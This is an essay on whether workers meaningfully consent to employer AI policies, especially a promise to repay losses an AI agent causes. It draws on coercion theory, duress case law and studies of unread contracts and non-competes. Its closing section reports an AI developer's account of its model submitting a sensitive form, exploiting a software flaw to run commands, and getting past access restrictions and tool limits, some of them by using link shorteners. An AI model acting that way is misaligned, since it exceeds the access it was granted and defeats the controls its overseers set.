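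Participants did not all agree that workplace requests are coercive. One thought asking every employee would be fine and the problem arose only when an employer singled somebody out. This is partly right, since a general request doesn't suggest that the company is targeting a particular worker. But it also makes a refusal more visible if everyone else has agreed. The same participant did not think consent had to be enthusiastic, because people often trade their data for a service unenthusiastically.

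The study has limits beyond its size. The researchers recruited through organizational email lists and direct messages, which may have attracted people who already cared about privacy. They also taught participants the five-part test before asking about the app, so participants unsurprisingly found that the consent screen fell short of it. No one in the study had to refuse a real request. Amellio, which collects data from a wearable sensor, is also more intrusive than most office software, so participants' comments about it apply more readily to xAI and Meta than to the analyst, whose agent handles clients' figures.

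### How observers misjudge the pressure

Managers and judges who were not in the worker's position have to estimate how free she was. Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns found that people are bad at this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), a study about police searches. They asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for an experimenter to look through in another room. A separate group only imagined the request and predicted whether a reasonable person would agree.

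In the first experiment, the experimenter asked one group to hand over their phones, while another group only imagined being asked. Most of the people who imagined the request thought a reasonable person would refuse, but 100 of the 103 people actually asked complied. They also reported feeling less free to refuse than the other group expected to feel. In a second experiment, the experimenter told people they could say no, but this did not significantly reduce compliance or make people feel freer.

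If the same bias operates at work, a manager who says "anyone could have declined" may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. Adding "participation is voluntary" to a form might also do less than employers hope. The analyst's situation was somewhat different from the laboratory participants', though. She could read her statement alone at her desk, which should make refusing less awkward than it was with an experimenter waiting for an answer. But she would have to keep seeing her manager at work, while the participants could leave and never see the experimenter again.

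A high rate of compliance does not prove that people acted against their will, because some may have had nothing on their phones that they minded a stranger seeing. Their reports of how free they felt are better evidence of pressure.

### Ways to refuse

In 2026, two American workers, David Durman and Erin Maus, each obtained a religious accommodation over AI from an employer. Because the employers granted the requests themselves, the accommodations set no legal precedent, and another company could refuse a similar request and defend its decision in court.

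Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a hardship is undue only if its burden is substantial in the overall context of the employer's business. If a worker objects to using AI on religious grounds, an employer could probably meet that standard more easily for an analyst whose whole department works through one AI agent than for someone who would rather write her own emails.

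A worker can qualify without belonging to a church, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, also recognizes moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. That might cover someone who believes it is wrong to use AI at all. It would not cover an analyst who has no moral objection to AI but thinks this particular agent gets premiums wrong, even though an employer worried about accuracy should want to hear her objection most.

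She might do better to raise it with colleagues. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees, unionized or not, who act together over their working conditions, so a joint petition is generally safer than a lone refusal. But enforcement can be slow. The former organizer in Chowdhary and colleagues' study described the National Labor Relations Board, which handles such cases, as "very slow and bureaucratic".

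The analyst could also accept the tool and object only to the word "solely" in her statement. This is a much smaller request than an exemption, because her employer could remove the word and still meet its AI target. She would still have to tell her manager that she has concerns.

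## When pressure makes consent invalid

The firings at Coinbase show that a worker can have good reason to fear refusing to use AI, but her fear doesn't by itself invalidate what she signs. Most people take jobs because they need the money, and few would say that this frees them from their contracts. Some pressure must therefore be compatible with valid consent, and philosophers have proposed several ways to identify the pressure that isn't.

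The analyst's checkbox is too mild to show where they disagree. Suppose instead that the employer asks her to sign a stronger form, promising to repay any loss the AI agent causes while she is using it. She might be a job applicant who will not get the post unless she signs. She might have worked there for three years when her manager tells her to sign or leave. Or the manager might say only that refusing will count against her when she comes up for promotion.

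### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that, in his view, one person coerces another if he wants to stop her from doing something, credibly tells her that he will make her worse off if she does it, and succeeds partly because she wants to avoid that outcome. The analyst's employer seems to meet these conditions. It wants to stop her from refusing, it tells her that she will lose her job if she refuses, and she signs to keep the job.

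Threats and offers can both attach an unwelcome result to a refusal. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" does this, but nobody thinks he coerces his customers. Nozick separates threats from offers by a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person worse off than that baseline. "Your money or your life" is a threat because a robber's victim would normally keep both. The travel agent is making an offer because his customers don't normally get free holidays.

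On this test, the employer is making the applicant an offer, because she had no job there to begin with, but is threatening the employee of three years, who would otherwise have kept her job. The promotion case depends on how likely the worker was to be promoted. If her manager had already told her the post was hers, she stands to lose something she expected. If she was one of eight candidates, it is hard to say she has lost anything.

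"Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick gives the example of a man who beats his slave every day. One day the man says he will skip the beating if the slave does a task for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave has learned to expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him, and "threat" is surely the better description. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer.

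The same ambiguity arises at work because an employer can change what its staff expect. If the analyst's company reissued its terms every January and dismissed anyone who declined them, she would expect to lose her job for refusing. If only that expectation mattered, the company's demand would no longer count as a threat, yet an employer shouldn't be able to change whether a demand is a threat by repeating it. She could instead appeal to what ought to happen, but then she would have to show that she ought to keep the job.

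Harry Frankfurt raised a different difficulty, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. An employer could describe "sign or leave" in the same way. If at-will employment is a series of short deals that either side may stop making, the employer has made next month's deal less attractive without taking away anything it owed the analyst. The comparison is imperfect because she cannot replace her job as easily as a customer can go to another shop. But that difference concerns her alternatives, which Nozick's baseline does not measure.

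### Rights and alternatives

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) argues that a proposal coerces someone if it both threatens to make her worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in.

The applicant's case does not meet the first condition, since she has no right to the job. The existing employee's case depends on what right she has to stay. If she works at will and has only the rights the law gives her, her employer may dismiss her for refusing, so threatening to do so is not coercion. If her contract allows dismissal only for cause, the same threat may be a threat to violate her rights. In the promotion case, she might have a right to fair consideration, but she can refuse and keep her present job, which is normally a reasonable alternative. Refusing would be a less reasonable alternative at a law or consulting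 firm that asks people to leave if they miss promotion.

Wertheimer's first condition could also refer to moral rights. Someone might hold that an employee of three years has a moral claim not to lose her job for refusing to bear the risk of her employer's software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepts several baselines and lets the issue at stake determine which one to use. That is sensible, but two people can then apply his test to the analyst and disagree.

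Serena Olsaretti's definition of a non-voluntary choice does not require a threat. A choice is non-voluntary if and only if someone makes it "because there is no acceptable alternative" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*). The standard of acceptability is objective, so a worker does not lack acceptable alternatives just because she regards every other job as beneath her.

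This reverses some of the verdicts. An applicant with no savings and no other prospects may sign non-voluntarily even though the employer has only made her an offer, while an employee of three years with a good offer from a competitor signs voluntarily even if her manager is threatening her. Under the definition, a signature is non-voluntary only if the worker signs because she lacks alternatives, so an applicant who has none but would have been glad to sign anyway still signs voluntarily. In the promotion case, the signature is usually voluntary, since the job the worker already has is normally acceptable.

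In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist and political philosopher Anthony de Jasay complains that Olsaretti's account allows a person to be forced without anyone forcing her. He is right that this makes her account a poor guide to blame. An employer that makes a fair offer to a desperate applicant has not wronged her merely because she is desperate. But the account has a narrower purpose that suits the analyst's form. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti treats voluntariness as a necessary condition for holding people responsible for their choices and making them bear some of the costs. A promise to repay $120,000 is an attempt to hold the analyst responsible in this way.

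### Where the pressure comes from

The lawyer and economist Hale (1923) argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* that the law itself creates much of the pressure to accept an employer's terms. A worker without property must eat, but the law forbids her to take someone else's food or grow her own on someone else's land. She therefore needs money, and to get it she must accept the terms of at least one employer. Each employer's power over her depends on how hard it is for her to find another.

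By this reasoning, all three versions of the analyst's case involve coercion, although the promotion case involves less. Hale did not think this made them wrong, because he used "coercion" without moral judgment. He thought workers also coerced employers when they obtained higher wages by threatening to quit. He also thought most attempts to confine the word to improper pressure were circular, because people call a form of pressure coercive when they dislike it and then condemn it for being coercive.

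| Test | New applicant | Existing employee | Promotion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Offer | Threat, if she would otherwise have kept her job | Threat only if she could expect the promotion |
| Wertheimer | Not coerced | Depends on her right to the job | Usually not coerced |
| Olsaretti | Depends on her other options | Depends on her other options | Usually voluntary |
| Hale | Coerced, which settles nothing about validity | The same | The same, but with less pressure |

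The baseline matters most for the existing employee. If it is set by her legal rights, her position can change even when her manager says the same thing. For the analyst in Leeds with ten months' service, "sign or leave" will start to threaten a legal right when Britain's shorter qualifying period takes effect in January 2027, although her rent and her prospects elsewhere will be the same as in December.

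A moral baseline does not depend on statute, but it brings back Hale's worry about circularity. To decide whether the employer has coerced the analyst, we must first decide whether it may make her job conditional on her covering its losses, which is most of what we wanted to know. Olsaretti's test is the most useful of the four for deciding whether she should pay, because it depends on her actual alternatives. But it gives different results for two colleagues who signed the same form and have different alternatives, so an employer would struggle to know which of its contracts are valid.

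### If hard choices voided consent

Millions of people accept their jobs because they cannot afford not to. If the analyst's lack of alternatives were enough to invalidate her promise, most employment contracts would also be void. The poorest workers would probably suffer most, because employers would be reluctant to rely on anything those workers agreed to.

In *Economic Duress* (2023), a special issue of the Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal, the contract law scholar James Gordley argues that courts cannot explain which contracts they cancel by saying that the victim's will was not free. In his view, someone who needs an operation to survive and pays the going rate chooses as freely as someone who buys food. Even a person who sells his bar because a buyer has threatened to have him beaten picks the option he prefers.

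The best reply is that consent can be good enough to bind someone to some terms but not others. The analyst's agreement could bind her to her hours, her salary and a duty to check figures without obliging her to repay losses caused by her employer's software. But anyone who gives this reply must explain why only the repayment promise is invalid, since an applicant signs the whole contract under the same pressure.

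One reason is that the standard for valid consent should rise with the stakes. A promise that could cost her more than a year's salary needs better consent than an agreement to start work at nine, so her lack of alternatives might invalidate her consent to the promise but not to the start time. It also matters whether she got anything in return. She earns a salary for her hours, but an employer may pay her nothing extra for taking on its losses.

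Gordley reaches a similar result by asking whether the exchange is fair. In his example, a ship is sinking and the only other ship nearby demands 99% of the value of the cargo for an easy rescue. He would have a court reduce the price and leave the rest of the agreement alone, since the rescue was worth having. A court could similarly cut the repayment promise and let the analyst keep her job. This answers the worry that most contracts would be invalid, but it weakens the argument about consent, because on his view the problem with the promise is that the exchange is unfair.

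The existing employee has a simpler argument than the applicant. She agreed to her salary and hours three years ago, and only the repayment promise results from the new threat. If a court removes that promise, both sides keep their original deal. The applicant's employer can answer that, without the promise, it would never have hired the applicant or would have paid her less.

### Why a threat of dismissal is rarely duress

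American courts use a test similar to Wertheimer's, which he developed by surveying how common-law judges reason. Under section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a person may cancel a contract if the other party obtained her agreement by an improper threat that left her no reasonable alternative. Whether the threat led her to agree is a subjective question. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), it does not matter if she was unusually timid.

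Under Section 176, some threats are improper whatever terms result: threats of a crime, a tort (a civil wrong such as assault), criminal prosecution, a lawsuit in bad faith, or a breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing under an existing contract. Other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair and the threat meets one of three conditions: carrying it out would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person who made it, earlier unfair dealing made it much more effective, or it is otherwise a use of power for illegitimate ends.

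An employer's threat to dismiss an at-will worker does not usually fit the first group, because the dismissal would be lawful. The second group seems more promising for a worker who has to promise $120,000 in return for nothing, but courts seldom accept this argument. Jonathan Harris, writing in the same issue of the Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal, finds that American courts reject workers' duress defences almost uniformly, whether the worker signed when she was hired, during her employment or when she left.

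Courts usually reason that a threat to fire an at-will employee is not duress, because the employer has a legal right to fire them. In New York, an at-will employee named Bazylevsky had to sign an addendum or be fired. The court accepted that the employer might have created a "terrible bind" but upheld the addendum because the threat was not wrongful, the Commercial Division Blog reports. In Tennessee, a trial court found that an employee named Dorgan had signed a non-competition agreement under duress. The appeals court disagreed because his employer had only said it intended to use a legal right, according to the employment law firm Littler.

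Financial need does not substitute for a coercive act by the other party. In *Zeilinger v. Sohio Alaska Petroleum Co*, a woman gave up her legal claims against the company that had discharged her. The Alaska court decided that her "burdensome financial circumstances" induced her to sign, not any coercive act by the company. Olsaretti might well call Zeilinger's choice non-voluntary, but the court considered who had caused her difficulties and why.

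Workers occasionally succeed in arguing duress. In a 1960s Texas appeals case, Mitchell had signed a release after his employer, Herrin Transportation, threatened to fire him. According to LexPlug's *Mitchell v. CC Sanitation Company*, the majority held that a jury could find duress from the combined effect of Herrin's much stronger bargaining position, the economic pressure on Mitchell, Herrin's financial interest in the release and the small amount Mitchell received for signing.

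The dissenting judge in *Mitchell v. CC Sanitation Company* thought an employer that could fire Mitchell for any reason could certainly fire him for this one. He added that Herrin, the employer, would have been easier to criticize if it had acted out of spite, with no money at stake. But an employer's financial motive is also a reason to doubt that the worker is getting a fair exchange, even if the employer is pursuing an ordinary business aim. The analyst's employer has the same kind of interest, because it saves every dollar she promises to repay. Her lawyer would certainly cite *Mitchell*, though the employer's lawyer would have many more cases to cite in reply.

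An employer can also threaten more than dismissal. Gordley describes *Mayerson v. Washington Mfg. Co.* (1972), in which an employer told a man that unless he accepted changes to his contract, he would be fired and "blackballed in the industry as a troublemaker". The court granted relief for duress. But in *Bachorik v. Allied Control Co* (1970), a New York court found no duress where a company told an executive that it would discharge him without severance pay and might disclose the discharge to prospective employers. The threats were similar in effect, but the difference seems to be that the first employer planned to damage the man's reputation, while the second warned that it might answer questions about him.

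Harris blames part of this inconsistency on courts mixing several tests. The test in the first Restatement was whether the victim had lost her free will, while the test in the second is whether she had a reasonable alternative. He wants all courts to adopt the second test. Until they do, he thinks it is generally good that some judges use the confusion to help workers in especially bad situations. This is a reasonable stopgap, but no worker could sensibly rely on it when deciding whether to sign.

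### When bad faith makes a difference

English law also requires that an illegitimate threat or pressure caused the victim to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. Its leading modern case on lawful threats is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a small travel agency in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but the airline's tickets and said the airline owed it commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice to end the agency's contract and cut its ticket allocation from 300 a fortnight to 60, both of which it could lawfully do. It then offered a new contract that required Times Travel to drop its claims for past commission. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

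The airline turned out to have owed much of the commission, but Times Travel still could not cancel the waiver. The airline had genuinely believed it had a defence, and all five justices agreed that there was no duress.

The justices disagreed about whether there would have been duress if the airline had known it was in the wrong. Lord Burrows would have found duress, because the airline would have been demanding in bad faith a waiver it knew it did not deserve, after deliberately making Times Travel more vulnerable. Lord Hodge, with whom the other three justices agreed, thought duress would require more reprehensible conduct. His examples include a shipowner that broke its contract, promised the customer a substitute ship and full compensation, and then waited until the customer had no time to look elsewhere before making it waive its claims.

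The timing of the demand therefore matters for the analyst. If her employer asks her to cover future losses, it is proposing a new term without claiming that she already owes it anything. Lord Burrows accepted that a powerful business may demand a high price for a new contract without committing duress. Suppose the agent has already sent out the wrong figures. The employer's lawyer advises it that the analyst owes nothing, but it tells her that she owes the whole $120,000 and must sign a repayment agreement to keep her job. This demand is in bad faith, so she would have an argument under Lord Burrows's approach. The majority would want to know what else the employer had done, for example whether it had spent weeks assuring her that she would not have to pay, during which she turned down another job.

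These remarks were about bargaining between businesses, so an English court might treat an employee more generously. It might also find a threat to dismiss her illegitimate if the dismissal would break her contract or violate her statutory rights. But Lord Hodge said that English law has no general doctrine of unequal bargaining power and no general duty of good faith in contracting. American law has a duty of good faith in performing contracts, and a threat to breach that duty is improper under the Restatement. An at-will worker benefits from this mainly in states whose courts apply the duty to dismissals.

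*Stott v Merit Investment Corpn* (1988), a Canadian case that the UK Supreme Court discussed, closely resembles the analyst's. A manager at an investment firm confronted an employee without warning and required him to sign a contract to pay off a client's debt to the firm. The employee had no time to think or see a lawyer, and he justifiably feared for his job. The Ontario Court of Appeal would have treated this as economic duress, but he got no remedy because his later conduct had affirmed the contract. An employee who signs under such pressure should object soon afterwards.

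The ambush seems to have mattered a good deal in *Stott*, and German labour courts treat it as a separate ground for invalidity. Since 2019, the Federal Labour Court has held that an agreement to end someone's employment is invalid if the employer negotiated it unfairly, for example by surprising the employee or exploiting their illness or poor German. The court does not examine whether the terms were fair. Martin Löhnig and Philipp Fischinger, who describe the rule in the Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal, consider it too vague and want the court to abandon it. A lawful threat of dismissal does not by itself make the negotiation unfair.

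### Miners and bakers

Lord Hodge thought Parliament rather than judges should deal with unequal bargaining power. American legislatures tried this more than a century ago, and the US Supreme Court had to decide whether they could protect workers from terms the workers had accepted.

In *Holden v. Hardy* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Utah law that limited work in underground mines and smelters to eight hours a day. A mine owner argued that the law interfered with his employees' freedom to work longer. Justice Henry Brown replied that owners and workers did not bargain as equals. Owners made the rules, he wrote, and workers were "practically constrained to obey them". Fear of being fired often led workers to accept conditions they judged bad for their health. Brown added that the owner's argument would have been more convincing coming from the workers.

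Seven years later, in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a New York law limiting bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. Justice Rufus Peckham, writing for a majority of five, saw no reason to think bakers less able than other workers to look after their own interests, and said they were "in no sense wards of the State". He distinguished *Holden* partly by arguing that mining was more dangerous. In dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan pointed to evidence that flour dust and long hours damaged bakers' health, and suggested that New York's legislators might have believed that need forced bakers to accept such hours.

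Peckham's argument depends on the bakers' competence, which nobody had denied. A baker can understand exactly what working sixteen hours a day will do to his lungs and still agree to it because he has a family to feed. Harlan and Brown were concerned with the baker's alternatives, as Olsaretti is. The Court moved decisively towards their view in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), when it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women, partly because of workers' weak bargaining position.

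A legislature can act on what usually happens when one side has most of the power, but a worker who claims duress has to prove what happened to her. None of these cases was about duress. The Court did not decide that any miner's contract was invalid, and Utah did not have to show that an owner had threatened anyone. A state could likewise forbid employers from making workers repay losses caused by AI tools without finding that the analyst, or anyone else, had signed under duress.

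## Whether people read the terms and could understand the risk

Even a worker under no pressure can fail to give meaningful consent if she doesn't know what she is accepting. The analyst would need to know what the statement beside her checkbox commits her to and how likely the AI agent is to cause a loss. Researchers have studied for years how well people know the terms they accept, mostly among online shoppers and workers who sign non-compete clauses. It is harder to study how well a worker can know the agent, because the vendor or employer has much of the relevant information.

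### Shoppers and students

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every 1,000 potential buyers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

These figures come from browsing records, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. In a 2009 draft with a smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues say they could see every page a person opened and how long she stayed there. They excluded visitors who came for other reasons, such as finding a manual, and counted a shopper as having opened the agreement if she spent at least one second on it. Surveys produce much higher figures for reading. In one survey they cite, about 80% of 182 undergraduates said they did not read contracts, while about a fifth said they read or at least skimmed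 them.

Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the agreement when the company was small or the product was a little suspicious, such as freeware. This is sensible, and it suggests that an employee may read her employer's form less carefully than a stranger's, because she thinks she knows who she is dealing with.

Offering a reward for reading the terms may not get people to read them if the offer appears only in the terms. The software company PC Pitstop once put a clause in its licence agreement offering possible payment to people who read it and got in touch. Ayres and Schwartz report in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize.

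The communication researchers Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, to test whether they would notice outrageous terms. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, and 93% accepted them. The terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment and let the company share their data with employers and the National Security Agency, but about 98% of the students missed these clauses. The few who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted.

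No court would enforce a clause requiring students to give up a child, and a student who noticed it could have taken it as a joke. Missing the data-sharing clause is more worrying because a real company might use one. In a follow-up study, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch partly blame service providers, whose sign-up screens are designed in ways that discourage reading.

### Workers and non-compete clauses

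A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or starting a competing business for some time after she leaves. It is fairly similar to the analyst's statement, because the employer writes it, the worker signs it along with other paperwork, and it doesn't affect her until something happens later.

In *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2021), Starr, Prescott and Bishara report a 2014 online survey of 11,505 American workers and job seekers. They estimate that 18% were working under a non-compete and that 38% had agreed to one at some time. Among signers, 88% said they just read the clause and signed it, and another 6.7% said they did not read it. Only 10% tried to negotiate, and 17% consulted a friend, a relative or a lawyer. Among people who knew they had agreed to a non-compete, 8.8% had discovered at least one that they had signed without realizing. This is probably an underestimate,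 because others may not have discovered theirs yet.

More than 30% of signers surveyed first heard about the non-compete after they had accepted the job. About a quarter of these late hearers said they would have reconsidered the offer if they had known. Late hearers were also less likely to negotiate than people who heard earlier (6% against 11.6%), and one explained, "i wasn't trying to make any waves on the first day". Only 11.4% of signers thought they would still have been hired if they had refused to sign, 61.6% thought they would not, and the rest did not know.

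Some of these people seem to have signed willingly. The most common reason they gave for not negotiating was that the terms were reasonable (52%), while 41% assumed the clause was not negotiable and roughly a fifth feared creating tension or being fired.

The shopping studies make the 88% figure for reading hard to believe, and a recent experiment gives another reason to doubt it. In 2023, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (*Clause and Effect*, 2026) worked with an investment firm to send about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The first task was to review eight résumés for up to an hour's pay. To take it, recruiters had to sign an eight-page agreement online, and the researchers recorded the time spent on each page.

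The researchers randomly gave recruiters one of three agreements. The first had no non-compete, the second had one on page seven, where the firm had previously put it, and the third had one on page one that recruiters had to sign separately. The third group also read about the clause in the first email. The clause was drastic for an hour's work, since it barred recruiters from competing with the firm anywhere in the United States for six months, in industries from finance to publishing.

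When the non-compete clause was on page seven, the median recruiter who opened the agreement spent about two seconds on that page, no longer than when the page had no such clause. A third skipped the page. When the clause was on page one, everyone spent at least six seconds there.

Moving the clause to the front made recruiters more likely to notice it but did not lead more of them to bargain. Only about 1% of everyone invited tried to bargain, and they wanted a better wage. The prominent clause cut the share who signed by 15% compared with having no clause, but the difference between the prominent and hidden versions was too small to be statistically reliable.

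These recruiters work in human resources, so they ought to know more about non-competes than most people. But they were freelancers with an hour's pay at stake, and someone starting a permanent job has more reason to read what she signs.

### From shoppers to staff

A licence agreement can run to many pages, whereas the analyst's statement is a single sentence next to the box she has to tick. She may well have read it. Her employer can also do things that no software shop can do to its customers, such as giving her paid time to study the policy, testing her on it and disciplining her if she ignores it. The US Department of Commerce does test its staff, through the quiz in its compulsory AI course. "Nobody reads these things" is therefore a weaker defence for an employee than for a shopper. (Courts often hold people to terms they did not read in any case, under what lawyers call the duty to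 read.)

But passing a test only shows that a worker understood the points it covered. A quiz on the analyst's policy would probably cover who has to check the agent's figures, and she would get that right. It might not cover who pays if she misses a mistake, so an analyst with full marks could sincerely believe that she had agreed only to be careful.

If she does some of her work on a personal AI account, her position is much more like a shopper's. The vendor's consumer terms are long, nobody trains her on them, and they may require her to cover the vendor's losses. Even Pandit and colleagues' reviewers did not always agree on what such terms said, and an employee signing up on her own is unlikely to understand them better.

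The timing is also worse for AI policies than for most non-competes. An employer that adopts an AI tool in 2026 can't have told the staff it hired in 2023 about the terms of using it. They all get the statement after they have turned down other jobs and perhaps moved house for this one. Some of the workers Starr and colleagues surveyed could see the non-compete clause before accepting the job.

### Clauses that work without being enforceable

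Research on non-competes suggests that an unread clause can do harm even if a court would refuse to enforce it. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) found that workers with non-competes changed jobs less often, and more often avoided competitors when they did, even in states that do not enforce the clauses. These workers were no less likely to search for jobs or get offers, but they frequently declined offers from competitors because of their non-compete. Those who thought a lawsuit was likely gave this reason more often.

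Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, show that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-competes bind them. Telling employees the truth about their own clause changed what they believed and what they said they would do, but the clause still seemed to affect how they thought about a new job. So an employer can benefit from leaving a void term in the contract even if its staff are well informed about the law.

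In the recruiters' experiment, a second investment firm offered the recruiters similar work after the résumé task. The non-compete had no detectable effect on whether they took it until about four weeks later, when the first firm sent them a routine reminder of their obligations. After that, moves to the competitor fell by 52% among recruiters with the hidden clause and 36% among those with the prominent one. The researchers had required the first firm never to enforce the clause, but the recruiters did not know this.

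For the analyst, the equivalent of the reminder would be an email from her manager the morning after the error, with her clicked statement attached. She might have given it two seconds in March, but she will read it closely now. If she believes it obliges her to pay, she may offer to repay the $120,000 in instalments, or resign quietly so that her employer drops the matter, without asking whether she owes anything. Similarly, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found across four studies that fine print consumers had not read when they signed still affected them, to their disadvantage, once they discovered they had been deceived.

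This result weakens the case for treating a signature as evidence of choice, because the clause had little influence on the recruiters while they could still refuse it without losing anything, and affected them mostly after they had signed. A worker who fears a debt may also be slower to report the next mistake, which is bad for the client and the employer too.

### Can a few readers protect everyone?

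The best-known defence of unread contracts comes from Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who argued in 1979 that a minority of buyers who read the terms can protect those who don't, as long as the seller cannot tell them apart. A seller with harsh terms loses the buyers who read them. If there are enough of those buyers, the seller does better to offer everyone good terms.

Suppose a company has 1,000 potential customers and makes $50 on each sale. A harsh term would save it another $5 per sale, but everyone who reads the term would shop elsewhere. With good terms, the company earns $50,000. With the harsh term, it earns $55 from each customer who doesn't read it, so it earns more if 90 or fewer of the 1,000 read the term. In general, a company that makes a profit of *m* per sale and would save *s* with the harsh term will use it when the share of readers is below *s*/(*m* + *s*), which here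 is one in eleven.

If only two of the 1,000 read the terms, as Bakos and colleagues found, the company loses two sales and earns $54,890. In their own calculation, which used the real term of maintenance and support, they estimated that a software company would do better to lose every informed buyer than to pay for that term. They thought this would probably still be true if ten or even a hundred times as many people read the agreement. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example, a third of buyers were informed.

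The data are a serious problem for the argument as it applies to software, but they do not prove that software terms are unfair. Companies also worry about their reputations, and some relax harsh terms for customers who complain reasonably. A separate study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 licence agreements found that almost all were more restrictive than the law's default rules, although not all went as far as the law allowed.

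Hiring differs from selling software in ways that make it both harder and easier for a few readers to protect everyone else. An employer makes far fewer contracts than a software company, but losing one good engineer over a clause can mean months of searching for another. Employees also talk to each other. If one member of a team is married to an employment lawyer, the whole team may soon know what the statement means. A union can employ somebody to read every policy for people who never open one, which is close to what Schwartz and Wilde had in mind.

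Publicity sometimes gets a term withdrawn as well. In his *Written Testimony for the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship* (2019), Starr quotes an 18-month non-compete that Amazon had a temporary packer sign in 2015. After a journalist published it, Amazon reportedly withdrew the clause from hourly workers' contracts. An AI policy that made junior staff liable for a chatbot's mistakes could embarrass an employer in the same way.

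However, the argument requires that the seller cannot treat readers differently, and an employer easily can. A software company gives every customer the same licence, but an employer that receives a well-informed objection from a senior actuary can delete the sentence from her copy and leave it in everyone else's, so her objection protects only her. The objectors may also want different things from their colleagues. In the recruiters' experiment, the prominent non-compete put off women more than men, and people with high asking rates more than people with low ones, so an employer that listened only to those who refused would not hear from a representative group of its staff.

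Most importantly, the careful reader has to be able to go elsewhere, and she has to see the terms in time. Employers seldom put their AI policies in job advertisements, so an applicant cannot compare two of them as she could compare two salaries. The analyst, who was already in the job when the statement arrived, would have to resign to have the same effect as a shopper closing a browser tab. (Whether wages make up for risks that workers misjudge is a question for the economic case.)

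### Warning only of the surprises

Alan Schwartz later proposed, with Ayres, a scheme that does not depend on anyone reading a whole contract. A company would first test what its customers think the contract contains. Terms that match or exceed their expectations would need no special notice. A term worse than they expect would bind them only if the company disclosed it in a warning box with a standard border set by the government. The company would have to list these terms in order of importance to customers and could not pad the box with harmless ones.

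The idea would also work well for the analyst's employer, which could show the statement to 50 analysts and ask what would happen if a wrong figure cost a client $120,000. If most of them answered "I'd get a warning" but the employer meant "you would pay", the box should address that difference. If the employer also meant only a warning, it would learn that it had nothing to disclose, and might drop the word "solely".

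A firm with eight employees can't run a meaningful survey, though it could use one done by a trade association. Another problem is that the scheme depends on what workers already expect. If many employers began to charge staff for AI errors, workers would come to expect it, and the term would no longer need a warning even though it was just as harsh.

The recruiters who saw the non-compete on page one had something close to a warning box, so their behaviour suggests how workers might respond to one. Fewer people signed. Those who did sign earned no more for it and did not bargain more, and they were more likely than the hidden-clause group to work for the competitor later, perhaps because the people willing to sign included more who did not expect to get caught. A warning lets a worker turn down a job because of its terms, which is much more useful if she has another offer.

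### What reading cannot tell a worker

Suppose the analyst has read the statement three times, and it now states plainly that she will repay any loss caused by a figure she failed to correct. To judge whether that is a good deal, she also has to know how often the agent will make a costly mistake that she doesn't catch.

Suppose she gets 200 answers a month from the agent, or 2,400 a year. If one in 10,000 contains a $120,000 mistake that gets past her, her promise would cost her an average of $28,800 a year. If the rate is one in 100,000, it would cost her $2,880. She can't learn the true rate by using the tool, because even at the higher rate she has about a 79% chance of having no such mistake in her first year. An employer with 50 analysts could tell much sooner, because it would expect about 12 of these mistakes a year at the higher rate and about one at the lower.

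Some failures are also ones that few office workers would think to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its AI model, Claude, did things it should not have done on real websites and systems. Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

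These were evaluations and internal uses, so they don't show how often an agent that looks up benefits figures would go wrong. But they do show that an agent can go wrong in how it gets an answer as well as in the answer itself. If the analyst's agent took a client's premiums from a database it had no permission to open, every figure could be correct and her check would find no errors. Her employer might still have a legal problem, and her name would be on the work.

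*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The analyst cannot do the same, because someone else decides what her agent can reach.

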